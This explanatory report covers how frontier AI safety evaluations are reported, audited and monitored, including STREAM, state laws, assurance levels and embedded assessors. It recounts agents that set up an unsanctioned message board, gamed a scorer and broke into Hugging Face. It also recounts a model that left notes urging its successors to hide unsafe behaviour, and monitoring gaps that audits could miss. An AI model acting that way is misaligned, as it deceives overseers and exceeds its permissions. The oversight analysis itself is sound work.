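*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, published in August 2025 by researchers from METR, SecureBio, the policy institute GovAI and Stanford University. It lists 28 criteria in six categories: the threat the test is relevant to, how its designers built and graded it, how testers elicited the model's capabilities, how the model performed, the baseline for comparison, and how the company interpreted the results.

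Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a fuller one. For statistical uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or a similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of test runs. Another criterion asks for results under different test conditions. McCaslin and colleagues show why with a hypothetical model whose average score rises from 47.3% to 63.7% when testers give it extra supporting software, more computing power and the best of five answers.

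The criteria on interpretation cover more than readers need to compare scores. A company should say what evidence would have changed its conclusion, how long its safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether staff disagreed about them. These items are probably the hardest to report honestly, because they would reveal a rushed review or internal disagreement.

A grader gives one point for each criterion that a card fully satisfies, half a point if the card meets only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. The card itself must contain the information, even if the test's designers have published it elsewhere. McCaslin and colleagues think that a card needs full marks on every criterion before outsiders can scrutinise the evaluation properly, which is a very strict requirement.

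STREAM is free for any developer to use and comes with a three-page template. Its designers tried to ask only for what a company would already know after a careful evaluation, and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. A company can withhold dangerous details if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government testing institute, which then vouches for them in the card. Outsiders can also grade a published card without the company's permission, so a developer that ignores the standard may still be graded against it.

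Reed and colleagues applied STREAM's criteria to three model cards published in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. Two analysts separately graded the reporting of most tests, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. OpenAI's o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on its best-reported test and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 reached at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19.

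The companies could have improved their reports by copying one another. All three used a version of SecureBio's virology test, but only Google gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human experts' scores. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one card, and seven were met by none. The missing items included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of what results would have overturned the company's conclusion.

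These cards were among the most detailed of their time. Some other companies had published no card for their flagship model, or too little to grade, so the industry as a whole would have scored lower. But the grades are well over a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. For example, OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.6 Sol used the harder format of the virology test and a warning line based on experts' scores.

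STREAM has two limits as a common evaluation standard. It covers only question-and-task benchmarks in chemistry and biology, not cyberattacks or loss of control. It also grades the report rather than the evaluation itself, so a company could earn full marks for clearly describing a poor evaluation.

### The Frontier Model Forum's guidance

The Forum's guidance is looser but covers more kinds of test. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* distinguishes three purposes:

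- A maximal capability evaluation looks for the upper limit of what a model can do, usually before the developer adds safeguards. Testers may use any available method, including further training.
- A safeguard evaluation measures what harmful help remains once the safeguards are on. The developer should repeat it after changing the safeguards, training the model further or adding a tool.
- An uplift study compares people who use the model with people who have only other resources, such as web search.

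In the invented example, the 69% comes from a maximal capability evaluation and the 35% from a safeguard evaluation. Those two labels alone would have prevented much of the confusion.

A companion brief from the Frontier Model Forum applies the scheme to biology and divides hazardous knowledge by the stages of an attack, from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) extends its guidance on safety frameworks to hacking.

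Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends that testers examine the finished product as well as the underlying model, vary the wording of their prompts, and consider how much the model adds beyond a web search. It also suggests publishing some test questions and keeping the rest secret, which limits leaks but still lets experts judge the test. Doing so would provide the sample question that all three of the 2025 cards lacked.

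Non-members can read and use all this guidance for free. But it has no scoring system or required fields, so a company could follow it in good faith and still not report the number of attempts. The Forum also drew the best practices mainly from interviews and workshops with its members' experts, so non-members had less say in them.

### Reporting laws in California and New York

A developer can ignore STREAM and the Forum without penalty, but California and New York have passed laws that require reports from large developers, whether or not they pay into a voluntary fund. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, with amendments that bring it close to the Californian law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie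 notes that several federal bills would require audits and incident reports, but none has become law.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* use the same thresholds. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those for later fine-tuning. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

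| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents from large developers | Safety framework, reviewed every year; transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | The same |
| Confidential documents from large developers | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
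| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same |
| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The transparency report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, autonomous crime or escape from control. Developers can publish the required information in a system card instead, and may redact trade secrets. Smaller frontier developers must publish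 only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. They must also report incidents, but New York's penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers.

Neither statute prescribes the tests. Each large developer sets its own danger thresholds and explains how it takes account of national and international standards and industry practice. A company could therefore comply by publishing a summary that readers cannot compare with other companies' summaries. California encourages disclosures that match the best industry practice but does not require them. New York may go further, because its Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking powers and could perhaps prescribe a format similar to STREAM.

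The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, so an event that worries the whole industry may not have to be reported. The definition covers catastrophic harm, and it covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make it work). It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents probably doesn't meet the criteria for death, injury or catastrophic harm. Whether it counts as deception of the developer would depend on what the agents did to OpenAI's own controls.

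The public will not see most of what authorities learn about incidents, because California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records requests. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), California's officials may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. From 2028, New York's office will publish an annual report with anonymised totals. This sharing and reporting may help governments notice a pattern, but customers will not be able to compare developers' safety records.

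### New York's charge on developers

The New York State Senate bill also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement, which covers its ownership and contacts, and paid its share of the oversight office's costs. The department divides those costs among the large developers in "pro rata shares", and the office can penalise a company that does not pay on time. The bill does not specify the size of the charge or whether the shares depend on revenue.

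This is a compulsory pool, but its money is used differently from that of the proposed AI Assessment Fund. The charge covers the cost of administering the law, such as receiving and reviewing reports, and the bill does not mention paying evaluators to test models. A company that objects to funding tests of its competitors' models would therefore have less reason to object, though, as with FINRA, it could not refuse to pay and stay in the market. New York has decided that supervising compulsory reports requires shared money, which voluntary reporting does not need.

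### Whether reporting changes conduct

Evidence from other industries suggests that public reports can improve behaviour when the readers matter to the company. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied water suppliers in Massachusetts after federal law began to require annual water quality reports. They found that requiring larger suppliers to mail the reports to customers reduced those suppliers' total violations by 30% to 44%.

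Reporting can also lead companies to improve their scores without making their products safer. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that public report cards on heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania led hospitals and surgeons to favour healthier patients, and that sicker patients ended up with worse outcomes. A developer could similarly choose tests that its model handles well, or train the model to refuse the particular questions that testers ask.

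There is limited evidence from AI itself. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which publicly grades companies' safety practices, moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh. Any pressure that public comparison puts on developers did not stop xAI from falling. But rankings are a crude measure, because a company can rise when others get worse.

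The state laws add a more direct mechanism by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. A large developer that skipped a step its framework requires, such as the extra safeguards OpenAI had to add to GPT-5.6 Sol, could now face a penalty in California. This gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. They are also allowed to weaken a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

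The fines are also small. The New York Law Journal (2025) calls the stakes "modest", and a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. The European Union also requires reporting and can impose larger fines. Legal fees and lost customers from an investigation might still cost a developer more than the fine.

### Selective reports and liability for false statements

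A company that writes its own report can leave out the worst results. A common format makes some omissions easy to spot, such as a blank field for the number of attempts, but it cannot reveal a test that the company ran and never mentioned.

Both state laws forbid frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbid large ones to mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. The legal risk probably deters companies from inventing results, but it is less clear whether it deters them from reporting results selectively. Suppose the company with the 35% score cited it to claim that its model lacked expert-level knowledge, and didn't mention the 69%. The claim would be misleading even though the score was accurate. But both laws excuse statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the company could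 argue that 35% reflected the product it was selling.

Someone also has to discover a violation before the state can act on it. New York's law gives private citizens no right to sue, so enforcement depends on the attorney general. California protects employees who report violations, and both states require companies to keep unredacted versions of their documents for five years. These provisions are most useful to an investigator who already has a reason to investigate.

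McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen as a warning. The company fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. It did this for years despite the risk of heavy penalties. The fraud came to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on the road.

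## Outside review of models and safety claims

The West Virginia researchers caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests because they could drive its cars. Outsiders can similarly test an AI model once its developer has released it. But they cannot see an unreleased model, the records of a release decision or the full results behind a system card unless the developer gives them access. An outside review provides that access for a limited time.

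### What a reviewer can examine

A reviewer can test the model, check whether the company followed its own safety framework, or examine the evidence behind a published claim. A release can pass one of these reviews and do badly in another.

SecureBio's review of GPT-5.6 Sol measured what the model knew about virology and how often it refused dangerous requests. A compliance reviewer would have checked whether OpenAI, after rating Sol High in biology, put every safeguard its framework requires in place before the first customers got access. If the framework sets no minimum refusal rate, OpenAI could have passed that check despite Sol's poor results on refusals. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, treat compliance separately from adequacy, which is whether the framework is strict enough to keep people safe.

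*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a review of evidence. Anthropic asked METR to comment on its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR reviewed Anthropic's method, evaluation results and descriptions of the safeguards. A reviewer like this can catch the selective reporting that a common format misses. In the invented example of the two companies with identical models, a reviewer who read the test logs would have found the 69% that the first company left out.

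Outsiders still rarely verify AI companies' specific claims. Brundage and colleagues say this is partly because the companies' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to confirm or refute.

### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. The levels differ in how much the auditor can see and how much the auditor must take on trust.

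| Level | Duration | Access | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents and interviews | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
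| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; computing records; records of decisions; staff in several departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine any decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that tampers with the monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year |
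| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; hardware checks; surprise inspections by several audit teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

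An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company says about itself. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, and also checks that the audited model is the one customers are using. But AAL-2 still depends on samples, which can easily miss rare lapses. Suppose a company made 40 release decisions in a year and skipped its own procedure in two of them. An auditor who checks five decisions at random misses both lapses with probability

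(35/40) × (34/39) ≈ 76%.

An auditor who checks 20 decisions still misses both about 24% of the time. If the company picks the sample, the odds are worse.

An accurate audit of one model can also miss risks at the company that built it. The developer may use a riskier model internally, or it may loosen a filter a week after the auditor leaves. In the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, some of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model, so a review of OpenAI's public products would not have covered them. To address these gaps, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They also want findings to lapse automatically when the system changes in an important way.

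One proposal is that AI auditors should do as financial auditors do and count it against a company when it refuses access without a good reason. This rule would be useful with a reluctant developer, because without it a company could get a better report by showing auditors less.

Several of the scheme's co-authors work for evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, that would gain work if companies adopted it. The levels describe how sure the auditor is, not how demanding the standard is, so a company could undergo an AAL-3 audit against a very lax set of rules. For results to be comparable across companies, developers would have to agree on both the rules and the level.

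### Checking a company against its own framework

By May 2025, 12 companies had published safety frameworks, and two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had committed to having outsiders review their compliance. Homewood and colleagues explain how such a review could work.

The reviewer first has to turn the framework's promises into things they can check. Suppose a company promises that its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, will stay accurate after release. The reviewer cannot observe that directly, but the company can list concrete controls that support it, such as naming two people to watch over the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter and meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random sample of these controls and records whether each is in place. Grading each promise as it stands takes less work but leaves more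 to the reviewer's interpretation. A company could also score its processes on a five-step maturity scale, but this takes more work, and few organisations use such scales to check compliance.

The evidence can come from:

- documents on how the company means to govern itself, such as organisation charts and board minutes;
- records of its procedures, such as internal reports and approval emails;
- observation of daily work, through staff interviews and meetings;
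- technical material, such as system logs, evaluation results and the reviewer's own tests.

Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing an accounting firm with an AI evaluator for compliance reviews, because no existing type of firm is an obvious choice to do them alone. The "Big Four" accounting firms have long experience with compliance work and confidential information but know little about frontier AI. METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had never carried out a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote.

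The proposal offers companies three versions of a review, each more ambitious than the last. In the minimalist version, an accounting firm reads the high-level documents once, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't have to wait for the result before acting. This would tell outsiders almost nothing. In the middle version, an evaluator joins the accountants every 12 months and they interview staff. The company publishes the overall result and delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas. In the comprehensive version, reviewers also see operational and technical evidence, and the company publishes a summary report. The middle version seems the least that could reassure a sceptical customer, because a bad result has no consequences in the minimalist one.

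Staff may hold back when they talk to a reviewer because they fear retaliation, or because a written finding that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could help someone sue it. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

Vague promises are a harder problem. If a framework says that the company "may" consult outside experts, the company complies whether or not it consults them. Compliance reviews could even encourage vagueness, as the state laws do, because a company that promises less can pass more easily. To counter this, reviewers could list every promise that was too vague to check, which would at least embarrass the companies that made them.

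Compliance reviews also hold each company to its own rules, so two developers could both pass with different tests and danger thresholds. To enforce a common evaluation standard, the reviewer would have to check every company against the same text, or the companies would have to write the shared standard into their frameworks.

### Four ways to review a non-contributor

A developer that stays out of a shared fund could hire its own auditor, invite a nonprofit that takes no payment, submit to government testing, or let a competitor examine its models.

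| Reviewer | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewer | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer | The developer | The developer | Depends on the contract, so largely the developer |
| Unpaid nonprofit (METR at OpenAI, 2026) | Donors, with free use of the developer's models | The developer, by invitation | The nonprofit writes the report; the developer can redact non-public information |
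| Government institute | Taxpayers | The government, but the developer must agree to testing before release | The government, within its agreements with developers |
| Competitor (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025) | Each company apparently bears its own costs | The two companies, by agreement | The tester, after sharing results with the other company |

#### An auditor the developer hires

This is the easiest review to arrange, since only the company and the auditor have to agree. It is also the one the signatories of the White House accord have promised, and a $1 million fee for an AAL-2 audit would be trivial for any of them. The expense is harder for a small developer to bear, because some costs, such as managers' and lawyers' time, hardly fall when the review gets smaller.

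The company can also decide how much outsiders learn. Technology firms often advertise that they have passed a security audit but show the report only to customers who sign a non-disclosure agreement. A developer could do the same with a safety audit, and the public would know that it had passed but not what the auditor checked.

Standard contract terms could prevent some of this. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators founded in December 2025, has published a set of minimum conditions called AEF-1, which SecureBio used when it disclosed how little time it had with GPT-6 Astra. AEF-1 bars payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. Evaluators can cite it in negotiations, but a company can still look for an evaluator that asks for less.

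#### An unpaid nonprofit: METR and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when some of them broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

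METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible exercises and were working together on ways to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

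OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. METR's private report contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others.

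METR secured one useful safeguard, a statement at the front of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. Readers can't see what was removed, but they know whether METR thinks it matters. Other reviewers could include a similar statement at no cost.

OpenAI also gave more access than it had first planned. After the original two-day visit, METR raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited the team back. When a second private report pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI arranged a third visit and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. Even so, three people could not read all of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and they left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR itself describes as often unreliable.

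METR has since said that a thorough investigation should let investigators run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That search would have been hard to fit into an investigation whose scope left out the earlier training incidents.

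METR took no fee, but it still cared about OpenAI's goodwill. It acknowledges that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, it knew a harsh process might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of its judgement calls. It stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but any reviewer that can enter only by invitation will feel the same pressure, and another developer could have kept METR out altogether.

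#### Government testing

A government institute doesn't need a company's money, and it can test a publicly downloadable model without asking the developer. The US centre did this in 2025, when it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But to test a closed model before it goes on sale, the centre depends on voluntary agreements like those that Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026.

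The US centre has since stopped publishing its research, including its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. Associated Press reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials told Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

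Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result. But if results aren't published, customers can't use them to compare developers, and a company that does badly faces no public pressure, even if every developer submits all its models to the centre.

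The British AI Security Institute is in a stronger position, with over 100 technical staff. Brundage and colleagues single it out for how much it shares about its methods and findings, though they still call the amount limited. Its tests of GPT-5 show that government testing can lead to fixes before launch. However, it also needs developers' consent for early access, and they are not required to act on its findings.

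A standards body that wanted to use government tests for non-contributors would need the government to commit, before testing began, to publishing at least a summary of the results. Otherwise, whichever officials were in charge when the results came in would decide whether to publish them.

#### Review by a competitor

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models. Each used its own staff and tools, so they exchanged labour rather than money. Each also switched off some of the filters around its models for the other's tests.

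Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describe how an AI agent built on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, starting from about 250 scenarios. Another Claude model then scored the conversations, usually without knowing which model it was judging. The tests looked for:

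- help with harmful requests;
- flattery and agreement with delusions;
- attempts at self-preservation;
- unprompted whistleblowing;
- the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight.

No model showed extreme misbehaviour. o3 did at least as well as Anthropic's best models on most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with misuse, including bomb recipes and plans for attacks on sporting events, often after a simple direct request. Every model except o3 had some trouble with flattery. o3 also refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of these deliberately extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

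OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas. The Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, and matched o3's perfect score on one test of keeping a password secret. They did less well than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On questions that can lead a model to invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which prevented some errors but made them less useful. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming in the tests.

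Both companies warned against using the results as a ranking, because each knew its own models better and had built its tests around them. For example, OpenAI's testers had written some of the prompts to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which may have made Claude look better. In one jailbreak test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for mistakes by its automated grader. Anthropic could not include o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools did not work with it. OpenAI concluded that more standardised testing software would make such exchanges easier, which is a practical argument for a common standard.

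Elon Musk has proposed making this a regular practice. In July 2026 he suggested that leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and give competitors a week or two of early access to new models. The government would step in only if a company ignored a security problem that others had flagged, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models*. In September he proposed that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies let one another test their models. He conceded that the scheme might not be perfect but thought it far more likely to find problems. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, citing CNBC, reported that his competitors had not agreed to it.

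The idea has advantages for a non-contributor, since competitors have expert staff, plenty of computing power and a strong incentive to look for faults. But the 2025 exercise was much easier than what Musk proposes, because the models were already on sale and no launch depended on the outcome. A competitor reviewing a model before release could raise a false alarm to delay it. Two companies that review each other repeatedly might also become lenient, since each knows that its own model is next. A week or two is also shorter than AEF-1's 20 business days. Competitors seem better suited to supplying tests and specialists to a neutral reviewer than to judging the models themselves.

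### When the examined company pays

Koivula and Tlaie's worry that auditors will favour whoever pays them has some experimental support from financial auditing. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged the same accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half imagined working for an outside investor. Although they had no real client to lose, the auditors who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules.

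Evidence from real audits is more mixed. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found that auditors of financially distressed US companies were no less likely to warn that a company might fail when they earned more from it for other services, such as consulting. They suggest that fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation kept auditors honest. This result may not carry over to AI evaluators, who also have reputations to protect but have no licence to lose and little history of being sued.

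**Fees that do not depend on findings.** This is the simplest safeguard, and OpenAI says it already follows it. It removes the crudest incentive but not the hope of being hired again. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a critical report adds a 50% chance of losing the contract, it puts

0.5 × 5 × $1 million = $2.5 million

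of expected revenue at risk, even though this year's fee is fixed.

**Rotation.** A limit on how long an auditor can serve one client reduces that sum, and in the final term it falls to zero. Italy long required listed companies to change auditor after nine years, divided into three terms. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) found signs that auditors were stricter in the last term, when they could not be reappointed. But a new auditor has to learn the client's business, and other research on Italy found higher costs and weaker audits just after a change. Rotation would be even harder in AI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. In a specialty such as biology, a developer might soon have to return to the same evaluator.

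**Assignment by a third party.** Here someone other than the company chooses the auditor. The best evidence comes from pollution audits rather than financial audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally hired their own environmental auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much assignment alone would achieve.

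Assigning auditors looks like the most promising of these safeguards for a developer that doesn't contribute to pooled funding. The developer could pay for its own audit through a regulator or standards body, which would pick the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues also mention payment by insurers, who lose money if an auditor is too lenient, and by large customers. They don't yet recommend a particular payment arrangement, but they would not let the audited company pay at AAL-3. Other rules from finance would be awkward to copy. For example, accountants often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees, and an evaluator with few possible clients would struggle to stay below that.

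As with a pooled fund, none of these changes guarantees the auditor enough time or access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators will remain in a weak position until the law requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be.

### Laws on audits

Illinois has gone furthest towards such a requirement. Its SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, so developers covered by the law will not be able to avoid outside review by staying out of a voluntary fund. How much the audits reveal will depend on the access auditors get. An audit at AAL-1 would find obvious gaps between a company's policies and its practice but would probably not detect deliberate concealment. An annual audit could also miss several models, since developers now release new ones every few months.

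California has signed two bills that deal mainly with reviewers. The 2025 text of one, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. A regulator that assigns auditors needs a list to choose from, and such a register could provide one.

SB 813 grew out of the idea of independent verification organisations, state-approved private bodies that check AI developers. Fathom has campaigned for laws of this kind. As first drafted in 2025, the bill would have given developers certified by such a body some protection in injury lawsuits. That protection would give a non-contributor a strong commercial reason to accept review. It would also make a lenient certifier very valuable to developers, so the state would have to inspect the certifiers too.

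Not all developers welcome mandatory audits. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores accuses technology companies of calling for regulation in public while paying lobbyists to oppose it. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat audit requirements in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI responded that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, such as a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

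The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Democrat Lori Trahan wrote with Republican Jay Obernolte and which has not become law. On 1 December 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It would override only state laws that are less strict, so Illinois could keep its annual audits if they went further than the federal rules.

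Trahan's bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and she would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, which improves the bill's chances, but President Trump could still veto it.

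## Continuing monitoring by assessors inside the company

Embedded assessors monitor what a developer changes between audits. They are outside evaluators who have standing access to the developer's systems, staff and records and usually work in its offices.

### What assessors can see from inside

Outside testers usually get a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late. A model can cause serious harm inside the company long before release, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures and controls, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluations itself, but events at OpenAI support all three points.

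The break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal testing, where OpenAI's monitoring had a gap that a written report could easily hide. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of traffic escapes its monitoring, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the hacking tests that led to the break-in. The percentage may well have been accurate, but an assessor with a list of the exempt tests would have seen that they included some of the most dangerous work.

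Training can also change a model in ways that don't show in the finished version. During one phase of training, OpenAI's o3 went from mentioning that it might be in a test 2% of the time to over 20%. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A tester who sees only the final model can't tell whether it has dropped such a habit or stopped showing it. After release, assessors can sample real conversations and check whether the safeguards described in the system card are still running.

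Suppose an update breaks part of a company's monitoring at a random time of year, and another update happens to repair it 20 days later. If assessors visit for three weeks once a year, the chance that they are there during the fault is

(21 + 20)/365 ≈ 11%.

With four such visits a year, the chance that assessors are present during the fault is about 45%. Permanent assessors are always present, though they may still fail to notice the fault.

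### A design for embedded assessment

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, want assessors to check at least three things. The first is whether the company's monitors catch harmful actions by its own agents and whether someone reviews the warnings in time. The second is whether agents can get out of their sandboxes (the closed environments they work in) or obtain permissions they don't need. The third is whether models behave as intended throughout training and use.

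To monitor a company continuously, assessors should have the same access as the company's own staff who do similar work. They would test live systems, interview employees, sit in on meetings and read incident logs, then compare what they learn from each. If the company refuses a request, it should give a specific reason.

The assessors should stay permanently, because monitoring systems and agents' permissions change too fast for occasional visits. Other regulators already work this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and federal bank examiners are continuously present at banks with assets over $500 billion. If there are too few assessors, Charnock and colleagues would accept regular visits of flexible length as a stopgap, with extra investigations after serious incidents.

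Assessors would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the assessors would state whether the redactions affect their conclusions. A named senior company employee would be accountable for the response to each finding. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government agency if the board did nothing. Charnock and colleagues concede that referral to an agency will be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary.

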